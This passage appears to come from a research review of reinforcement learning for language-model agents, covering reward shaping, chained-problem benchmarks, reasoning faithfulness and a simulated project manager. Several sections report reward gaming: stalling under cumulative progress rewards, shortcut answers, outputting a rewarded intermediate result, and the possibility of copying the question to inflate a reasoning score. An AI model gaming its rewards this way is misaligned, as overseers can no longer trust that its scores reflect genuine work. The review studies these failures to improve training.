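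Reinforcement learning also increased the average number of turns the model took per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 32 for the supervised checkpoint to 94 for T1. T1's reward did not penalize extra turns.

### Rewarding the change in progress

A program can sometimes measure progress directly, which removes the need to predict it. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, did this for agents that work through a series of images and must save notes, because each image disappears when the next one arrives. Every task has a graph of subgoals with their prerequisites. A subgoal counts as verified only if the evidence for it and for all its prerequisites is valid. Leaving out a small bonus for partly successful memory searches, the reward for action $t$ is

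$$r_t=\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}-\frac{e_t}{N},$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the share of subgoals verified so far, $N$ is the number of subgoals, and $e_t$ is 1 if the action was an error and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding the agent at every step for its total progress so far can favour stalling. Suppose a task has five subgoals and a limit of ten actions. One agent verifies a subgoal with each of its first four actions and then does nothing, for a cumulative reward of 6.8. Another verifies one subgoal every second action and finishes the task, but collects only 5.0. Rewarding the change in progress at each step instead gives the first agent 0.8 and the second 1.0, so the agent that finishes the task scores higher.

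Chen and colleagues tested the difference on a 3-billion-parameter model, keeping the starting model and training budget fixed. Strict completion means every subgoal, including the final answer, passes its check.

| Training reward | Strict completion, 500 episodes | Strict completion, 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Change in progress, no prerequisite gates | 25.2% | 14.5% |
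| Change in progress, no gate on the answer | 23.4% | 14.5% |
| No progress reward | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Cumulative progress | 22.6% | 12.0% |

Rewarding the change in progress beat rewarding cumulative progress by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6). Rewarding cumulative progress did slightly worse than giving no progress reward. The prerequisite gates, which withhold credit for a subgoal until its prerequisites are met, made little difference. Removing them all lowered performance by 0.6 points, or three episodes in 500. Removing only the gate on the answer appeared to lower performance more than removing every gate, which suggests that some of the smaller differences are noise.

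*Tev* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 9-billion-parameter agent. Rewarding changes in progress raised its success rate by 4 percentage points compared with giving a reward only at the end. Rewarding the level of progress at each step made attempts longer, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted anything.

The 7-billion-parameter version of ViStep-RL shows most clearly where the gains came from. Both reinforcement-learning runs started from the same supervised checkpoint and used the same number of attempts and updates.

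| Stage | Correct answer | Strict completion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Supervised training | 55.0% | 46.5% |
| Then GRPO on the final answer | 58.0% | 48.5% |
| Then ViStep-RL instead | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Supervised training accounts for 36.5 of the 50 points gained in strict completion. GRPO training with a reward for correct final answers added only 2 points, and the full method, ViStep-RL, added another 11.5. Strict completion favours ViStep-RL because its reward is based on the same checks, but ViStep-RL also gave more correct answers than the GRPO run, which was rewarded directly for them.

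The extra 11.5 points came from two changes. ViStep-RL uses the progress reward, and it also compares each action with others taken at a similar stage of the same task and updates the model on only a few actions per attempt. The progress reward alone reached 54.0% and the action-level updates alone reached 53.5%, so the way the optimizer assigned credit mattered about as much as the denser reward.

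Comparing individual actions can give noisy estimates for single steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the step, and sets the mix for each decision according to how unlikely the model's response was. This method had the highest average success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop among the methods compared.

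### When denser rewards fail to help

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) found that rewards at every turn consistently beat a reward at the end in search and game tasks. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a sparse reward with two denser ones in a text game, under two training algorithms. With one algorithm, success was 41% under the sparse reward, 29% under the moderately dense one and 58% under the densest. With the other, success was 35% under the sparse reward and 55% under both denser ones.

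In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), a sparse reward beat a simple dense one, 68% to 54%. The paper attributes 70% of the gap to the sparse run's learning rate, which was three times as high. It attributes most of the rest to the dense reward causing updates on turns that didn't separate good attempts from bad ones, such as reading information. When training settings differ, a comparison of two rewards can mostly measure the effect of those settings.

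### Transfer to unseen tasks

A model trained with a denser reward could also learn the quirks of its training environment. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, tested whether gains carry over to other environments. Corecraft, built by Surge AI, simulates customer support at a computer parts retailer, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. They used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass over 1,000 tasks. The reward was the share of an expert's criteria that the final response met. A language model judged whether the response met them, which is a looser check than running a program.

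| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Parallel (several function calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is the least surprising because that benchmark also involves customer service for a shop. Toolathlon, whose tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, is a stronger test of transfer. The model also became more reliable on Toolathlon, solving 17.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%.

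The gains came from the reinforcement-learning run, since the model had no new supervised stage. Mehta and colleagues attribute them to the realistic, varied tasks and the experts' detailed criteria. But they did not train a comparison model with a pass/fail reward or in a simpler environment, so almost any practice with tools might have produced some of the same transfer.

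## Tracking how one step depends on another

The prerequisite gates in ViStep-RL build dependencies between steps into the reward. When the reward depends on the final answer alone, a model learns to track a dependency only if losing the earlier result usually makes that answer wrong.

Researchers study this by linking problems that models can already solve, so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Each problem stays about as hard as before, so if accuracy falls further than their individual difficulty would explain, the extra drop must come from having to solve them together.

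### Linking problems into a chain

*R-HORIZON* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, builds such chains from existing mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem is about a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to find the number of stack sizes up to 2,024 for which Bob, who moves second, can always win. The answer is 809. The second problem is about a walk that takes Aya four hours at a certain speed, including a coffee stop. The linked version replaces "four" with the first answer minus 805. A model that solved the first problem can recover the missing number, since 809 − 805 = 4, and the answer to the second problem is still 204 minutes.

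In general, let $a_i$ be the answer to problem $i$, and let $m_{i+1}$ be a number without which problem $i+1$ can't be solved. The method replaces that number with a variable

$$v_{i+1}=a_i+(m_{i+1}-a_i),$$

where the prompt gives the bracket as a single constant, here −805. The prompt states the link outright, so the test measures whether a model can follow a dependency, not whether it would notice one.

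A chain counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. If $p_i$ is the share of attempts in which the model solves problem $i$ on its own, the expected accuracy on a chain of $n$ problems is

$$p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n.$$

This is the horizon-length formula with a different accuracy for each step. Most of the 25 models in the benchmark score well below what it predicts on long chains. The expected figures in this table are estimates based on each model's average accuracy on single problems.

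| Model and problems | Single problems | Five linked, expected | Five linked, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |

Linking the problems barely reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on the 2024 set, but cut it to less than half of what was expected on the 2025 set. A general inability to track dependencies would have lowered accuracy on both. The model may have seen the 2024 problems during training, which would help it recognise them even with a number missing.

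The errors also suggest that dependencies are only part of the difficulty. *R-HORIZON* counts a dependency error when a model solves the earlier problems but miscalculates the link to the next one. These errors became more common in longer chains but remained a small share of the total. Most failures were mistakes within a single problem. Models also often stopped before answering every problem, and they spent too many tokens on the early ones. Mistakes tended to come 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into the response for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 to 10,000 tokens in for the 32-billion-parameter model.

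Still, the 7-billion-parameter model did significantly worse on linked MATH500 problems than on the same kind of problems placed side by side without links. A single mistake fails the whole set in both cases, so errors that spread down the chain can't explain the difference. The links must cause more first mistakes, perhaps because a problem is harder to work on when one of its numbers is a variable.

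### Training on single problems and on chains

The main ablation in *R-HORIZON* uses R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length. Each run applied GRPO to a different kind of training data. By default, the reward was 1 if the last answer in the chain was correct, but one run required every answer to be correct. The linked average covers pairs of problems from three competition sets and chains of eight from MATH500.

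| Training | Single problems, average | Linked problems, average | Eight linked MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 20.1% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 74.3% | 21.3% | 8.4% |
| Pairs | 76.1% | 36.5% | 21.4% |
| Pairs, every answer required | 75.9% | 40.2% | 26.8% |
| Chains of four | 73.7% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Chains of one to four | 72.8% | 43.1% | 47.8% |

Ordinary single-problem RLVR raised accuracy by 7.9 points on single problems but only 1.2 points on linked ones. On AIME 2024, it raised single-problem accuracy from 48.3% to 57.9%. If the chance of solving a pair were the product of the chances of solving each problem, accuracy on pairs should have risen from about 23% to 34%, but it went from 16.4% to 16.7%. Accuracy on chains of eight fell by 3.4 points, but with 500 test chains that is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance.

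Training on pairs helped both kinds of test. Training on chains of four scored higher still overall, but only because of its results in the MATH500 column. On the three sets of pairs alone, it averaged 40.7%, compared with 41.6% for training on pairs and 44.7% for training on pairs with a stricter reward that required every answer. Training on longer chains therefore helped with longer chains, while the stricter reward helped most on chains of the length used in training.

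None of these runs trained on several unlinked problems at once, so the gains might come from learning to budget tokens across a long response. The models trained on chains used fewer tokens per problem, which is some evidence for this. Ordinary RLVR can also help with chains. A longer, three-stage run on single problems raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 36.6 points for single problems and 9.1 points for pairs.

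### Separating step accuracy from depth

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, offer a simple model of the shortfall. They chain school mathematics problems from GSM8K and split reliability into two parts. The single-step reliability $p$ is the probability of solving one problem. The depth-dependent reliability $\sigma_j$ is the probability of handling whatever step $j$ of a chain adds, such as keeping track of intermediate values. If $s_j$ is the probability that everything is still correct after step $j$, then

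$$s_j=p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},\qquad s_0=1,\qquad \sigma_1=1.$$

For a chain of $h$ problems, this gives $s_h=p^h\,\sigma_2\sigma_3\cdots\sigma_h$. If every $\sigma_j$ is 1, the ordinary product is left.

The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 68.5% of pairs. It solved 35.1%, so $\sigma_2 = 0.351/0.685 = 0.51$. The same calculation gives 0.69 for the third step, 0.40 for the fourth and 0.64 for the fifth. These values don't decline smoothly, and they reflect anything that changes when problems are joined, including prompt length. A low $\sigma_j$ therefore shows that accuracy fell below the expected rate, but not that the model forgot or misused an earlier result.

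Motwani and colleagues use these figures to dispute Sinha and colleagues' argument that small gains in step accuracy compound into much longer horizons. Training on single problems alone raised $p$ from 82.8% to 86.8%. If success on a chain of five were $p^5$, it would have risen from 39% to 49%, but it rose from 3.6% to 3.9%.

The two positions are closer than they look. If the $\sigma_j$ stay fixed, a gain in $p$ still compounds, but it multiplies a very small number. Motwani and colleagues' model would predict a rise from 3.6% to only about 4.5%, and the observed 3.9% is not clearly different. Sinha and colleagues' formula also needs the accuracy of a step within the chain, which is $p\,\sigma_j$, and accuracy on isolated problems overstates that. When $\sigma_j$ is around 0.5, there is far more to gain from raising it than from raising $p$.

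### Short chains, long chains or a curriculum

To raise $\sigma_j$, Motwani and colleagues trained the model on single problems, then on pairs, then on longer chains of up to five. They trained for 200 steps at each length and rewarded only the final answer. They compared this curriculum with three other ways of using the same amount of computing power.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 linked | 3 linked | 4 linked | 5 linked |
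|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training only on chains of five gave the model very little to learn from. It solved 3.6% of them at the start, so about three-quarters of GRPO groups of eight would contain no success. The curriculum avoids this because practice at one length raises the success rate at the next. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7% before training.

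Motwani and colleagues also analyse this mathematically, using a simplified model in which the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to $N s_h$, where $N$ is the number of sampled responses and $s_h$ is the success rate on the full chain. If each step initially succeeds half the time, every added step doubles the number of samples needed for a useful update. Under a curriculum that moves to longer chains only when the model is nearly perfect at the current length, that number grows only in proportion to the length of the final chain. Their actual curriculum didn't meet this condition, because it moved from pairs to chains of three when the model was solving 56% of pairs.

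It is harder to explain why training on mixed lengths made the model much worse on pairs, since the mix contained plenty of easy problems. In *R-HORIZON*, a mix of lengths worked as well as chains of four. That experiment started from a stronger model and kept only chains with an expected accuracy above 25%, so most groups probably contained some successes. Using a curriculum and selecting problems by difficulty therefore both seem to keep training problems within the model's ability.

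The curriculum also improved performance on chains longer than any it included. On chains of six to eight, the model trained on the curriculum outperformed the starting model even with 128 attempts per problem, while a model trained on single problems did not. This is an exception to Wu and colleagues' finding that RLVR's advantage often disappears over many attempts.

In the hash-hop test, a model follows links through a shuffled list of random codes, which is closer to pure dependency tracking. Curriculum training raised accuracy from 16.0% to 18.7%, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it to 14.8%. The gain is small, but the test is unrelated to school mathematics.

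### Larger models

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) linked problems in much the same way. They trained two versions of each Qwen3 model, at sizes from 4 to 30 billion parameters, one on single problems and the other on linked pairs, and rewarded only the final answer. They then tested both versions on chains of three problems, longer than either had trained on.

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
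|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Linked training thus helps at every model size, though the comparison at 30 billion parameters may overstate the benefit. After training on single problems, the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one, which suggests that that training run went badly.

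Xu and colleagues also ran the control missing from *R-HORIZON*. They measured a 4-billion-parameter model's average over six standard benchmarks after four kinds of training:

- 28.1% after single problems
- 24.8% after pairs placed side by side without a link
- 28.0% after linked pairs with the intermediate value supplied
- 30.3% after linked pairs in which the model had to find that value itself

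The gain therefore came from having to work out the first result and use it in the second problem, not from handling two problems in one response. However, the scores are on ordinary problems, so they show that linking the problems made the training more useful but are only indirect evidence that the model became better at tracking dependencies.

In one comparison from the same paper, ordinary RLVR on normal problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.3 points on single problems and by 6.6 points on pairs. If the chance of solving a pair were simply the product of the chances of solving each problem, the gain on pairs could have been at most about 4.7 points, so the training seems to have helped a little with combining problems as well.

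Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, chained small programs instead of written problems. Their method can automatically join two programs whenever the output of one has the right type to be the input of the other. In one kind of task, the model works through a chain in order, and the reward is the share of steps it completes before its first mistake. In another, the model sees the starting value, the final value and a shuffled list of operations, and has to find an order that gets from the first value to the second. The second kind is closer to real planning because the model has to work out for itself which steps depend on which.

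With the same 300 programs and the same amount of training, two 14-billion-parameter models scored higher on average when trained on combined tasks than on separate ones, at 51.3% versus 48.8% for one model and 61.1% versus 60.1% for the other. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, logic, instructions and long documents, and none of them tests dependency tracking on its own. The combined tasks also included sets of independent problems, so the gains can't all be attributed to chaining. Xiang and colleagues found that scores were highest with chains of five and fell at six, but all their scores for chains of two to six are within half a point of each other.

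### When an outcome reward favours the right steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when a reward for the final answer teaches the right sequence of operations. In their model, the policy already has a fixed set of operations and only has to learn which one to use at each step. They define the task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step as

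$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the policy uses the operation at this step})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it uses a different one})}.$$

The expected update is proportional to $1-1/\rho$, so training reinforces the operation when $\rho$ is above 1 and suppresses it when $\rho$ is below 1, as with unscored traits. If $\rho$ is at least $1+\alpha$ for the right operation at every step and below 1 for every wrong operation, training finds the correct sequence. The bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the sequence's length and with $1+1/\alpha$.

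The size of $\alpha$ depends on how often a wrong step still leads to a correct final answer. If this happens with probability $\lambda$, then $\alpha$ is at least $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. When $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is at least 1 and the factor $1+1/\alpha$ is at most 2. When $\lambda = 0.9$, the factor can reach 10. The model therefore learns correct steps more slowly when the check is lenient or when it often recovers from mistakes.

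In the worst case, partly correct work earns nothing. Suppose the task is to multiply together a hidden selection from $d$ numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. The policy goes through the numbers and decides whether to include each one. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, whether it contains one mistake or ten. If the policy starts by choosing at random, a correct decision about one number helps only when all the others are correct too, so

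$$\rho=\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-(d-1)}}{\tfrac12}=1+\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}.$$

With 20 numbers, the advantage is about two in a million. Barzilai and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in ordinary reasoning problems, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of success.

A weak starting model can also cause failure. In the paper's example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy writes two more digits, each of which is 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice always passes the check, writing 2 twice passes only if the prompt was 1, and all other outputs fail. Suppose the policy writes 1 with probability $p_0$ at each step. If it starts with 1, it succeeds with probability $p_0$. If it starts with 2, it succeeds with probability $(1-p_0)/2$. Starting with 1 is better only when $p_0>1/3$. Below that threshold, training pushes the policy toward writing 2 twice, and its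 success rate settles at 50%, even though writing 1 twice would always succeed.

Linking problems can be seen as a way of increasing the advantage of a correct first step. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% of the responses they analysed had the right final answer but the wrong intermediate value, so a reward for the final answer depended almost entirely on getting the first problem right. The link is less reliable in *R-HORIZON*, where models often solved the last problem in a long chain despite mistakes in earlier ones. The paper suggests that they may have seen the problems before. A model can therefore earn a reward for the last answer without solving the earlier problems, which may be why requiring every answer to be correct worked better.

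### Right answers without the right steps

Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* on two tasks where a program can check both the solution and the final number. Activity Scheduling asks for the largest set of activities that don't overlap. Longest Increasing Subsequence asks for the longest series of rows in a table whose values keep rising. The rows must stay in order but don't have to be adjacent. With the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the solution is the last three rows and the answer is 3. Each puzzle has only one best solution, but a model can get the number right without finding it.

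Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it only for the correct number. For each test puzzle, they took the most common result among 256 responses. On Activity Scheduling, the share of correct numbers rose from about 24% to 68%, and the share of correct sequences from 0.4% to 34%. On Longest Increasing Subsequence, the numbers also improved, but the sequences remained poor. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short final answer.

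Rewarding the exact sequence instead helped on both tasks.

| Task and measure | Reward for the number | Reward for the exact sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity Scheduling, number | 68% | 74% |
| Activity Scheduling, sequence | 34% | 72% |
| Longest Increasing Subsequence, number | 58% | 63% |
| Longest Increasing Subsequence, sequence | 8% | 42% |

Alam and Rastogi conclude that the reward for the number taught the model shortcuts on the second task. They also show that simple features of the table predict the trained model's answers well but don't predict the original model's answers at all. This is weaker evidence than the sequences, because some of those features are approximate solutions to the puzzle and would also predict the answers of a model that solved every puzzle properly.

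Even a correct sequence doesn't show that the model followed the steps it wrote down. The standard method for Activity Scheduling starts by sorting the activities by finishing time, and the trained models usually began with a list they presented as sorted. Under the exact-sequence reward, this list was completely correct only about 2% of the time, but the final schedules were mostly right, so they can't have depended much on the list.

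Rewarding the sorted list directly taught the model to give the list as its final answer, and its accuracy on the task fell to almost zero. A combined reward for the number, the sequence and the sorting restored accuracy but didn't improve sorting on the test puzzles. Rewarding an intermediate result can therefore teach the model to produce that result without teaching it to use the result.

### Testing whether the reasoning causes the answer

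Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the connection directly. They cut off a model's reasoning after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made it answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. Their measure of causal importance is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{\operatorname{JS}(p_1,p_T)+\dots+\operatorname{JS}(p_T,p_T)}{T},$$

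where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A value near zero means that the model was about as likely to give its answer at the start of the reasoning as at the end. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 kinds and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

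Yu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning mattered by repeating the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, the models that answered immediately scored about 5 points higher on average. On puzzles where either measure was high, the models that reasoned first scored 18 points higher.

A model that scores low on causal importance may still have tracked dependencies internally, without using the text. The measure also averages over the whole response, so a model will score low if it works out its answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking, even if that first tenth was essential. The results come from small models and puzzles that often need no written reasoning. On tasks that require written reasoning, such as Sinha and colleagues' matrix chains, models have to rely on the text for some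 of the intermediate results.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to strengthen the connection. On eight kinds of puzzle where both measures had been close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples. Final accuracy also rose, but the examples had taught the model new strategies as well as encouraging it to write them down.

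The other way needs no examples. They added either measure to the reward during training:

$$r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\text{CIR},$$

where SR is sufficiency and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ worked best at 1. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed such copies before scoring.

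## Managing a workflow for a stakeholder

A project manager has to work out which tasks depend on which, and the client's preferences partly decide what counts as a good result. In a chain of linked mathematics problems, by contrast, the prompt states every dependency and each answer has one correct value. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) introduces Manager Agent Gym, a simulator of project management. The paper compares GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the simulator and concludes that RLVR seems to help with planning but not with adapting to a stakeholder's preferences.

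### A simulated project

The manager in the simulator is a language model that directs workers and does none of the tasks itself. It starts with a goal, a team and a task graph, in which each node is a task and each arrow means one task needs the result of another. The workers are AI agents and simulated humans with different skills, and some join or leave partway through. A simulated stakeholder can answer the manager's questions and change the priorities.

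At each step, the manager takes one action, up to a total of 100. It can assign a task, split one into subtasks, rewrite its instructions, add a dependency, send a message, check on progress or do nothing. Workers then carry out any assigned task whose prerequisites are complete.

The 20 workflows include launching an airline route, recalling a product, negotiating a contract and running a marketing campaign. Masters and colleagues ran each one with five random seeds. In some workflows the stakeholder's priorities change during the project. In the standard pattern, the stakeholder favours speed at first, quality from about a third of the way through, and compliance with rules from about two-thirds.

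In one run, GPT-5 managed work on a report about whether a bank holds enough capital. It split a task into five subtasks, assigned one to a credit-risk modeller, and added a dependency so that nobody would extract data before someone had defined what data the report needed. Of its first 30 actions, 24 assigned tasks, four looked up which workers were available, and none sent a message.

### The five measures

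Masters and colleagues score each run on five measures. All but the last run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

- Goal achievement is the share of the available points that the project's deliverables earn. A workflow has 10 to 25 deliverables, worth 12 to 18 points each if they are critical, 8 to 12 if major and 3 to 8 if supporting. A language model judges each deliverable, mostly by answering a yes-or-no question.
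- Constraint adherence is zero if the manager breaks a hard constraint, which also ends the run. Otherwise, the score falls with each violation of a soft constraint.
- Preference alignment is a weighted average of scores for the things the stakeholder cares about, such as quality, speed and cost.
- Stakeholder management is the average of six scores for how the manager communicates and coordinates. It is zero if the manager and the stakeholder never communicate.
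- Workflow completion time is the number of simulated hours until the project ends or the manager runs out of actions.

If $w_i$ is the weight of preference $i$ and $s_i$ is the score for it, preference alignment is

$$w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\dots+w_ns_n.$$

For legal workflows, the weights are 35% for governance, 25% for compliance, 20% for quality, and 10% each for speed and cost. The scores and the change in priorities in the table are invented.

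| Preference | Score | Weight at first | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 0.4 | 35% | 15% |
| Compliance | 0.6 | 25% | 25% |
| Quality | 0.8 | 20% | 20% |
| Speed | 0.9 | 10% | 30% |
| Cost | 0.7 | 10% | 10% |
| Preference alignment | | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The manager's alignment rises from 0.61 to 0.71 although it did nothing differently, because it happened to be fast already. With other scores, alignment could fall even if the manager worked hard to adjust. Alignment therefore measures how well the result suits the stakeholder, not whether the manager adapted.

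### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as managers

Masters and colleagues had each model manage the full set of workflows, using the same prompts and measures. The two models managed them very differently.

| Action | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a task | 2,594 | 2,882 |
| Split a task into subtasks | 15 | 217 |
| Rewrite a task's instructions | 36 | 281 |
| Add a dependency | 9 | 234 |
| Send a message | 509 | 213 |
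| Check status | 126 | 15 |
| Do nothing | 107 | 12 |

About three-quarters of each model's actions assigned tasks. With the rest, GPT-5 mostly changed the plan, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and checked on progress. Averaged over 100 runs, GPT-5 added about two dependencies per project and GPT-4.1 added one for every eleven projects. The gap in status checks may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-5's total of 15 probably leaves out its lookups of available workers. It made four of these in the first 30 actions of the bank project alone.

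GPT-5 achieved more of the goals, most clearly in data analysis and product launches, where it scored 0.6 to 0.7. Its average over all 20 workflows was only 0.313. Both models had low to moderate scores for preference alignment, constraint adherence and stakeholder management, with little difference between them.

Masters and colleagues conclude that RLVR "appears well-suited to sequential decision making". They think it helped GPT-5 break down work and track dependencies. They take the lack of progress on the other measures as a sign that current training objectives don't produce preference adaptation by themselves, and they call for new ones. *ARCANE* (2025), by some of the same authors, trains a manager to draw out a stakeholder's preferences and write them as criteria.

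### Other explanations for the results

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in much more than RLVR. Masters and colleagues describe GPT-5's training as "RLVR-style", but the paper they cite for this, *Tülu 3*, is about another developer's models. GPT-5 also reasons before it acts, and in Sinha and colleagues' tests, reasoning first helped even models without RLVR-style training. A second comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, in an environment with simulated users called UserVille, has the same problem.

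GPT-4o judged the results, to keep either manager's model from favouring its own work. But the AI workers also run on GPT-4o by default, according to the documentation of DeepFlow's *Manager Agent Gym*. With default settings, GPT-4o would therefore have judged deliverables it had produced itself. That shouldn't favour one manager over the other, but it could distort the scores for both. The AI workers also produced much of what the scores measure, so their ability limits what any manager can achieve.

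In the documentation's main code example, the manager receives the stakeholder's preference weights at the start. If the experiments worked the same way, the manager did not have to find out what the stakeholder initially wanted, and the preference scores measured only whether it acted on those wishes and adjusted to later changes.

One of the six scores for stakeholder management also falls as the manager sends more messages. For $m$ messages, the score is

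$$\max(0,\,10-m).$$

GPT-4.1 sent about 5.1 messages per run and GPT-5 about 2.1. If the messages were spread evenly over the runs and all of them counted, GPT-4.1 would have scored 4.9 out of 10 on this item and GPT-5 would have scored 7.9. The difference is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would put GPT-4.1 behind by $0.3/6=0.05$ in overall stakeholder management. Since the two models had similar totals, GPT-4.1 may have done slightly better on the other five items. The real penalty may be smaller, because some of these messages probably went to workers and might not count.

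The penalty makes sense if the stakeholder is busy, but a manager also finds out what someone wants by asking questions. Other items in the same measure reward clarifying preferences and negotiating, so the total combines rewards and a penalty that can offset each other. A manager could therefore get better at learning preferences without its score changing.

### When less management works better

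It is also unclear whether GPT-5's extra planning caused its higher goal scores. Masters and colleagues tested GPT-5 with three ways of managing. The step-by-step manager chooses freely among the actions. The random manager must use a randomly drawn action but fills in the details itself. The third manager, Assign-All, reads the task graph at the start, assigns every task to the most suitable worker and then takes no further action.

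| GPT-5 manager | Goal achievement | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assign-All | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Assign-All never splits a task or adds a dependency, yet it achieved far more of the goals than the step-by-step manager. If the paper's standard deviations describe the spread across the 20 workflows, the two managers' differences in goals and constraints are each about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

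The step-by-step manager completed 80% of the tasks in its graphs but earned only 31% of the points for deliverables. Much of the work that it organized evidently didn't lead to a finished product that the judge accepted. Projects also took longer, at 46.9 simulated hours on average, because later tasks often had to wait for a simulated human. Assign-All was much faster in 16 of the 20 workflows and saved 83 hours on the marketing campaign. (Speed means little without results, as the random manager took only 2.7 hours and completed no tasks.)

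Step-by-step management followed constraints better in workflows built around documents and audits, such as contract negotiation, scoring 0.579 for constraint adherence compared with 0.419 for Assign-All. In workflows with a lot of practical work, such as launches and campaigns, Assign-All led by 0.373 in goal achievement. Whether a model should plan more therefore depends on the project, so the number of planning actions is a poor measure of how well it manages.

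Newer systems show a similar pattern. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave five systems a stream of computing tasks on one shared machine. The systems could decide how many tasks to run at once. A fixed rule of two at a time came within four percentage points of the best policy that let the system decide. Running one task at a time was much worse and left 73% of the tasks in heavy workloads unclaimed. Guidance on managing heavy workloads made the systems claim more tasks but complete fewer.

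Managing a workload was also partly separate from solving the tasks in it. When each task ran alone, GLM-5.3 scored 74.9% on the medium workloads and Kimi K3 74.3%. When the same tasks arrived as a stream, GLM-5.3 fell to 53.9% and Kimi K3 only to 68.1%. Zhu and colleagues used tasks from existing benchmarks with fixed checks, so their results cover scheduling but not a client's wishes.

Delegation can make a strong model perform worse. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. With search and code tools, it scored 35.1%. When it could also pass work to other models, it scored 21.2%, because it often relied on the weaker GPT-5 mini.

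### Newer managers and changing requests

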